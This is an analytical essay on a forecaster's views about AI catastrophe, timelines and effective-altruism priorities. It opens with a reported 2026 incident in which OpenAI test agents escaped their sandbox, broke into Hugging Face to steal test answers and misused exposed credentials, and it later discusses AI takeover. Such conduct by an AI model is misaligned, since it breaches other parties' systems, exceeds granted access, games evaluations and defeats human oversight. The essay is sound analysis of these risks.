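Five months after the essay appeared, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without anyone telling them to. The agents had escaped their isolated environment and were looking for the answers to the test, which measured how well several models could exploit security weaknesses. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the intrusion, though it didn't yet know which model was involved. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that the models were its own and that it had reduced their safeguards for the test.

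In *Thoughts on the recent OpenAI hack* (2026), Zhang compared the agents to a student who is told to be creative in a test and breaks into a house to steal the answer key. He was most worried that the incident involved no obviously malicious user. Governments and companies had concentrated on stopping customers from misusing released models, while the most powerful and least guarded models will always be inside the AI companies. He called for outside auditors, compulsory logging for untrusted models, and public reports of every incident this serious. He admitted he had no great plan for reducing the risk from models companies use internally.

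Zhang also suspected that OpenAI hadn't dealt with the intrusion, and perhaps hadn't known about it, until Hugging Face disclosed it. OpenAI first said that its own security team had discovered the activity. Both accounts turned out to be largely right. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) says that the company received a security alert on 19 July and linked the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, three and four days after the disclosure. A team at OpenAI had seen agents gain forbidden internet access as early as late May, but the people who led the response to a related problem in July hadn't grasped how significant that access was.

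He also suspected that there might be more major incidents of this kind that nobody outside the companies knew about. By 28 July, OpenAI had found no others of similar severity in its review, though it had found a few cases in which its models used exposed credentials to get into accounts on other services. These findings don't show whether anything similar has happened at other companies.

The incident weakens the objection that firms won't run agents they can't control, since OpenAI did so, at least in a test. But OpenAI then locked the main model away and delayed some training, as one would expect of a company with strong reasons to want control. The incident also supports St Jules to some extent, because people at both companies could stop the agents. The agents were trying to get test answers, in a test that had told them to attack software. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot"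 showing that agents without proper safeguards can take dangerous actions "that no human directed". The incident is good evidence for Zhang's second and third steps, but much weaker evidence that an AI would try to take over the world or could succeed.

### Takeover, tyrants and terrorists

In a 2026 forum comment, Zhang said he was more concerned about takeover and "extreme concentration of power" than about "random wanton destruction by terrorists (human or otherwise)". An AI takeover means AI systems gain lasting control over the world against human wishes, while extreme concentration of power would leave a small group of people in control. He said one reason for this ranking was another writer's analysis, which he had not checked in detail but whose conclusion he mostly agreed with.

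His reading of the Hugging Face incident supports the same conclusion. If the strongest and least guarded models stay inside the companies, a rogue model or a company's leaders could use abilities that a terrorist can't get. This advantage may not last, since OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to become comparably capable soon. Terrorists would also have to kill nearly everyone, or leave the survivors unable ever to recover, to cause an existential catastrophe, while a dictatorship that nobody could remove might cause one with most people still alive.

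The essay barely covers concentration of power. A reader suggested adding it, since a few people controlling obedient superhuman AIs might still make life terrible for everyone else. Zhang thought the topic suited other introductions better. He said that most readers already distrust technology executives with absolute power, and that the image of a bad chief executive taking over the world might overshadow his other points. He could imagine writing about it in future.

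### Three years or thirty

Zhang wrote in February that AI would probably surpass people at almost all important tasks "relatively soon". He thought this probably wouldn't happen in 2026, but he couldn't say whether it would take 3 years or 30. He reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought it could happen as early as 2027, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected it in 5 to 10 years. Zhang said he had thought about AI timelines more than most people in the field, partly for work, but that the right response was still to be "highly confused" about exact dates.

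He added that this uncertainty didn't weaken the case for urgency and, "if anything", strengthened it, but he didn't explain why. Whether uncertainty adds urgency depends on what someone believed before. People who were sure that superhuman AI was 30 years away could wait, and should hurry once they learn that it might be 3, but those who were sure it was 3 years away would have less reason to hurry after becoming unsure. Zhang's claim counters the common reaction that there is no need to act yet because nobody knows.

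Uncertainty also makes it harder to choose what to fund. Paying for a graduate to spend several years becoming a good safety researcher may be an excellent use of money if there are 30 years left but nearly worthless if there are 3.

Evidence from late 2026 is mixed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarised a METR report which found that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Most of the increase probably came from AI doing AI research. Mowshowitz thought a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems keep building better AI systems, less than a year away.

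Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, instead looked at how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the lengths extrapolated from METR's results were 33 times those OpenAI observed internally and 41 times those Google observed. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or a delay of only 20 months at one doubling every four months, but Naam also found that the gap was growing.

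Zhang has said that METR's graph, despite many problems, captures something true about how far AI has automated software work. He saw no equally good measure for persuasion, which an AI might use to gain power without controlling any robots. In a 2026 comment, he argued that experiments on AI persuasion can't predict when it will become superhuman, and might not even detect that it has. He also thought people shouldn't be shocked by a sudden jump in AI's persuasive ability, because companies have put less effort into persuasion than into coding.

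He doesn't appear to have replaced "3 years or 30" with a narrower range. But after the Hugging Face incident, he warned employees of AI companies in *Thoughts on the recent OpenAI hack* that their window for influencing their employers from inside was "vanishingly short", because those companies were probably trying to replace them with AI.

### A probability he hasn't given

Zhang doesn't appear to have published a probability of AI catastrophe, which is surprising for a forecaster who cares about the difference between 17% and 20%. Readers can't derive one from the essay either. If a reader gives each of the first three steps an 80% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are, there is about a 50% chance that all three are true. If disaster follows in half of those cases, the total risk is about 26%, but if it follows in one case in a hundred, the total is about 0.5%. A reader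 could accept nearly everything Zhang wrote and reach either figure. The essay's confident tone isn't a good basis for choosing between them, because he deliberately left out many of his usual expressions of doubt.

He came nearest to giving a figure of his own in the exchange with the user who was comfortable with human disempowerment. He said that this person sounded sceptical but seemed to hold fairly typical probabilities of existential risk. Real sceptics such as titotal and Vasco Grilo, he said, put the risk closer to a person's lifetime chance of dying from a lightning strike than from heart disease. He was describing other people's estimates, so the heart disease comparison can't be taken as his own, but it shows how far apart he thought the two camps were.

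Grilo agreed with the description and put the probability of human extinction over the next ten years at one in a million, about the same as his chance of being killed by lightning in that time. For the lightning figure, he assumed that the chance of being struck is one in a million each year and that one strike in ten is fatal.

Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 for AI covers a century, which is about 1 in 100 per decade if the risk is spread evenly. That is 10,000 times Grilo's figure for extinction from every cause. At Zhang's 2021 price of $100 million per basis point, removing a risk of 1 in 100 would be worth $10 billion, and removing Grilo's would be worth $1 million. People whose estimates differ this much will disagree about AI funding even if they agree on what a given reduction in risk is worth.

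Grilo also offered to bet up to $10,000 against short AI timelines, in reply to Zhang's draft of the four steps. Zhang answered that the bets he had seen Grilo post looked like bad deals for the other side. He called that good business on Grilo's part, since people had accepted them, but doubted that he and Grilo could find terms they would both think worth taking.

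## How did his emphasis move toward AI, and what would reverse it?

Zhang may never have changed his mind about how dangerous AI is. When he asked in 2021 what a basis point of existential risk was worth, he based the question on Ord's estimates, in which AI already made up more than half of the total risk. But between 2020 and 2026, AI took up a growing share of his work and public writing.

| Date | What Zhang was doing or arguing |
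|---|---|
| March to June 2020 | Forecasts Covid-19 as an amateur |
| December 2020 | Joins Rethink Priorities to work on forecasting and longtermism |
| September 2021 | Warns that motivated reasoning is pervasive in EA |
| November 2021 | Prices existential risk as a whole and defends work on risks other than AI |
| Early 2022 | Starts at the LTFF, where his first substantial grant is for forecasting |
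| September 2023 | Wants the fund's next chair to understand AI alignment deeply |
| December 2024 | Calls technical AI safety arguably one of EA's most important areas |
| February 2026 | Publishes his four-step case that AI could end in catastrophe |

Zhang doesn't appear to have written anything that says he once ranked AI lower and explains why he changed his mind. The closest is his remark that the February essay was plausibly the most important thing he had written on Substack. That remark is weaker than it sounds, because he was comparing the essay only with seven months of newsletter posts, not with his forum posts or grantmaking, and he was asking readers to share it.

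Zhang writes less about other causes, but that isn't evidence that he cares less about them. In a 2026 forum comment, he said he had probably thought about climate change more than the vast majority of people in EA, though less than real climate experts. He was offering to advise someone, ideally a climate scientist or policymaker who had moved into AI safety, on an article.

Zhang's newsletter, *The Linchpin*, also still covers a wide range of subjects. Two pieces from April 2026 are about literature. One is a parody in which he trains a Chinese language model to produce a Borges story word for word, then declares the result far better than the original. The other praises Tomás Bjartur, a new science fiction writer. Both are also about AI, and in the piece on Bjartur he wrote that it seems inevitable that AI will eclipse human writing, whether it takes "one year or several". A list of his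 subjects would therefore understate how much he thinks about AI.

### The motivated reasoning critique

In September 2021, Zhang argued on the EA Forum that effective altruists are prone to motivated reasoning, which means reaching the conclusions they want to be true. He said this was because the movement gets little feedback on whether its work succeeds, its members depend on each other socially, and people who find its arguments unconvincing tend not to join. He also complained that organisations' estimates of their own cost-effectiveness rarely if ever came out negative.

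All of this applies to AI risk, where nobody can observe whether a grant prevented a catastrophe. If the people who stay in the movement are mostly those who already found the case for prioritizing AI risk convincing, their agreement is also weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgments. One commenter described how this could happen unintentionally, with members judging newcomers' reasoning partly by whether the newcomers agree with them on important questions, and so seeing agreement among everyone they consider sensible.

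Another commenter thought longtermism was especially vulnerable, because "a small chance X helps" can excuse whatever someone already wanted to do. One answer was that this logic fails because, even if only the far future matters, people still have to find the action that improves it most, which leaves them less freedom than most ethical systems do.

A commenter from Open Philanthropy offered a counterexample. Every time they investigated whether an AI project was worth funding on longtermist grounds, they concluded that it was nearly as likely to do harm as good, and they ended up funding almost entirely research and training. This is some evidence that funders can reach unwelcome conclusions about individual projects, but much weaker evidence that they would notice if the whole cause were overrated, since the commenter kept working on AI.

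The critique means that the movement should be less confident in any ranking of causes that rests mainly on its own consensus. It doesn't show that AI is overrated, because the same biases would affect people who work on farm animals or pandemics.

A year later, Zhang agreed with two criticisms of the post that people had sent him privately. The first was that he had treated effective altruists as a single group, when a small core makes most of the important research and funding decisions and had made very few of the decisions he criticised. The second was that he had looked only at things people did, although EA's bigger problem was arguably what it failed to do. Zhang added that he knew of no useful result from the post, and that it had probably wasted his time and his readers'.

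One commenter thought Zhang was being unfair to himself, because eleven other forum posts had cited the critique and it might have influenced many people slightly. Zhang replied that EA is small enough that he would have heard of at least one large change if there had been any. He said that if people cited the post without thinking any better, the citations just multiplied the waste. Another commenter pointed out that the announcement of a contest for criticism of EA had cited the critique, which seems more useful than he allowed.

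His concession about inaction makes it hard to say which way the bias runs on AI. People who dislike upheaval might be slow to move money into AI, while people with careers in AI safety might be slow to move out. Zhang funded AI safety work for several years, so he has a personal motive to believe it matters. In February 2026 he claimed only that safety research outside the companies, including research he had helped fund, could raise humanity's chances of survival "a little on the margin".

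### Changed beliefs, changed jobs or better AI

Zhang's jobs can explain much of the shift up to 2024. Rethink Priorities hired him to work on forecasting and longtermism, and he wrote about those. He then joined a fund that was concentrating on AI. He wanted its next chair to know alignment well because of the fund's workload, a reason he could have given even if he thought AI was no more dangerous than he had in 2021. He praised technical AI safety in a December 2024 post asking for donations to the fund.

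Zhang's jobs explain less of the shift toward AI in *The Linchpin*, where he chooses his own subjects. Progress in AI explains it better, and is the explanation he comes closest to giving. In *Meta on the simplest case for AI catastrophe*, Zhang (2026) thought the science-fiction tone of earlier introductions to AI risk was plausibly right at the time, but that introductions no longer needed it by 2026.

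His February essay also relies on evidence that didn't exist in 2020. He put AI's share of new Python code at 11% to 31% in December 2024, and estimated that by February 2026 it was writing 70% to 95% of the Python code in the United States. He also noted that Claude models before Opus 4 essentially couldn't spot conceptual mistakes that newer ones could often find with a hint.

It's harder to show that he came to think AI was riskier, because he never published a probability. In 2021 he preferred to argue from other risks because he found AI "very confusing", and by 2026 he thought he could lay out the danger in four steps, so perhaps the threat had become clearer to him. But the evidence that made AI risk easier to explain could also have raised his own estimate, and the growth of AI safety gave grantmakers more AI projects to fund. Most likely, his jobs led him to work on AI and its progress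 then gave him a reason to write about it for a general audience, but whether his estimate of the risk also changed is unknown.

### Four futures

In a 2026 exchange on the EA Forum, Zhang considered what he should work on if AI became much more capable but the world stayed mostly normal. He found this hard to imagine, so he described several ways it might come about and what he would do in each.

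| Future | What Zhang would do |
|---|---|
| Strong global governance slows AI or manages its risks | Work on AI safety only if the governance needs his help |
| Alignment turns out to be easy | Ask the AIs what he should be doing |
| Capabilities stall slightly above today's level | Probably work on something else |
| AI is extremely capable, still improving and still unsafe | Keep working very hard on AI risk |

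He thought that if the world still looked normal with much stronger AI, governance was the most likely explanation. He considered easy alignment, in which AIs far more capable than people do what people intend, less likely but possible. In that case, he said, his 2026 self wouldn't be the one choosing what to work on.

That answer leaves out the risk that a few operators could seize power with the help of an AI that reliably does what they intend. Zhang has said elsewhere that he worries more about extreme concentration of power than about terrorism. Even if alignment proved easy, somebody would still have to decide whose intentions the AIs should follow.

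The clearest reason he would leave the field is a stall in AI progress, for which he set a demanding standard. AI might first conquer a few more fields, as he thought it already had mathematics and cybersecurity, but progress would then have to be minimal for a few years. There would also have to be convincing evidence that AI can't automate AI research, and robotics, persuasion and long-run autonomy would all have to look stuck. Even then, he thought some people should still work on safety, perhaps returning to theory if current methods clearly wouldn't lead to general AI. He thought the problem would be manageable for most others.

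Late 2026 looks nothing like this. AI is already speeding up AI research, according to METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic. Persuasion is harder to use as a test, because if existing studies can't detect superhuman persuasion, as Zhang suspects, they also couldn't show convincingly that AI persuasion had stalled.

He also considered a mix of the governance and stall futures, which he called plausible. Another incident like the Hugging Face intrusion might end the push for general AI but leave impressive specialised systems, such as self-driving cars and biology models. He expected AI safety to have less money in this case than in either of the other two, though probably still more than in 2025 and 2026.

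### Three to five years without a catastrophe

Zhang thought it would be reasonable to believe that disaster was imminent if AI were extremely capable and nobody had solved alignment or governance. But if AIs were superhuman at science, long-term planning and acting in the physical world for, say, three to five more years without a major catastrophe, he thought he would probably be wrong "for some key reason".

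Zhang expects AIs with goals somewhat different from people's to act against them once they are capable enough to win. If AIs that capable existed for years and nothing terrible happened, one of his premises would probably be false. The AIs might share human goals after all, or people might have found a way to control them. He named easy alignment and good governance as the obvious explanations and allowed that there might be one he hadn't thought of.

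How much the quiet years should count depends on how soon he expects a catastrophe. Suppose someone is 80% confident in a theory that such AIs have a 50% chance of causing a major catastrophe within five years, and the only alternative is that the chance is 1%. After five quiet years, their confidence in the theory should fall to 67%. If the theory were instead that the chance is 90%, their confidence should fall to 29%. Zhang hasn't given a figure, but his readiness to conclude that he was probably wrong suggests that he expects trouble fairly soon after such AIs arrive.

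Zhang deserves credit for naming an outcome that would count against him, since people who warn of disaster can always say that it is still coming. But he didn't say what counts as a major catastrophe. The test period also hasn't started, because current systems are not superhuman at everything on his list, so a peaceful 2026 would be very little evidence either way. Funders have to choose long before the result is due. If those abilities arrived three years after his February essay, it would be due between 2032 and 2034, and if they took 30 years, around 2060.

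Quiet years would show, by Zhang's test, that catastrophe was not imminent, but donors would still have to work out why. Governance might have kept dangerous systems in check, in which case the danger was real and spending on it might have been justified. Or, if alignment had been easy all along, much of that spending would have been unnecessary.

Zhang thought he could be wrong either because AI wouldn't become much more capable or because it would but little else would change. He found the first much more plausible, so a stall in AI capabilities would be the early evidence against his priorities to look for.

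### MacAskill's wider agenda

Others in EA accept that AI will transform the world but disagree with a narrow focus on AI safety. William MacAskill (2025), a philosopher and one of EA's leading figures, described two common attitudes in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*. Some people thought EA had served its purpose by spotting AI early and could now fade away, while others wanted it to return to global health and animal welfare. He proposed a third way, in which EA would also help society adjust to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost any cognitive task as well as an expert and more cheaply.

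His list of neglected problems includes AI-enabled coups, the welfare and rights of AIs, mass persuasion and the governance of space. He suggested that about 15% of people in EA should work mainly on causes outside the traditional ones, rising to 30% or more. He thought people entering these fields would generally do more good than additional technical safety researchers. Safety already had well-developed training programs, and starting pay at some employers could be around $1 million a year, while many of the other fields had almost no entry routes for newcomers.

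MacAskill saw that this might not convince someone who thinks an AI takeover very likely, since preventing it could then seem like the only thing that matters. He replied that he had spoken to people with much higher estimates than his who still partly agreed with him. He also conceded that the new fields couldn't yet absorb many people, and that much of the work would achieve less if AGI were three years away. But he thought longer timelines deserved weight too, because they would give the movement more time to grow and people more time to make better decisions.

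Zhang doesn't appear to have published a response. He and MacAskill both worry about people using AI to seize power, though their views conflict on another point. That worry has spread among longtermists, according to Michelle Hutchinson's May 2026 post, *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* She found the shift confusing and was unsure how far to follow it, partly because it had plausible sociological explanations. Zhang's 2021 warning about motivated reasoning would justify the same caution.

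Zhang and MacAskill differ most on what follows if alignment proves easy. Zhang would ask the AIs what to do. MacAskill thinks several of the problems he raises would become more important, because even if AIs don't take over, people must still decide who holds power and how to treat digital minds.

MacAskill also complained that the EA Forum had become "pretty underwhelming". In a 2026 comment, Zhang was sceptical of claims that forums were dying. He said every forum he had used for long had felt as if it were dying, even during periods that people later remembered as golden ages, though he added that most did eventually die.

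### Do short timelines make other causes useless?

Also in 2025, Hayley Clatterbuck and a co-author at Rethink Priorities addressed a stronger claim, that the arrival of advanced AI makes work on other causes nearly worthless. People may believe this because they think that aligned AI will solve those problems anyway, that misaligned AI will kill everyone, or that AI will change the world so much that today's plans will be obsolete.

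Clatterbuck and her co-author answered that a lack of intelligence isn't always the obstacle. HIV already has excellent treatments, yet they cited an estimate that political decisions to cut support for health programs would cause 14 million deaths between 2025 and 2030. AI could help invent cheap cultured meat, but it could also make factory farms more profitable. If there is a 10% chance that AI destroys humanity, most work on other causes would still do good in the remaining 90% of cases. And if the future is too unpredictable to plan work on poverty, the same may be true of work on AI.

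One commenter noted that a malaria net lasts only about three years, so a donor has little reason to stop buying nets unless AI is going to transform the world almost immediately. Even if that happened in 3 years, the short end of Zhang's range of 3 to 30, a net bought today would already have provided nearly all its protection.

The best objection came from a commenter who agreed that other work keeps its value but thought AI almost always outweighs it. A project can be as good as before and still lose its funding to something better. Clatterbuck and her co-author had deliberately left that comparison out, and they acknowledged that some AI projects might be the most important ones available. Another commenter thought AI might make nuclear war and pandemics more likely, which would strengthen the case for funding work to prevent them.

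Zhang's 2021 price per basis point of risk reduction is consistent with the argument that AI outweighs other work, since he could use it without claiming that AI makes other work useless. By that measure, a pandemic project that costs less per basis point than an AI project should still take priority over it, however soon superhuman AI arrives, provided the pandemic project can reduce the risk in time.
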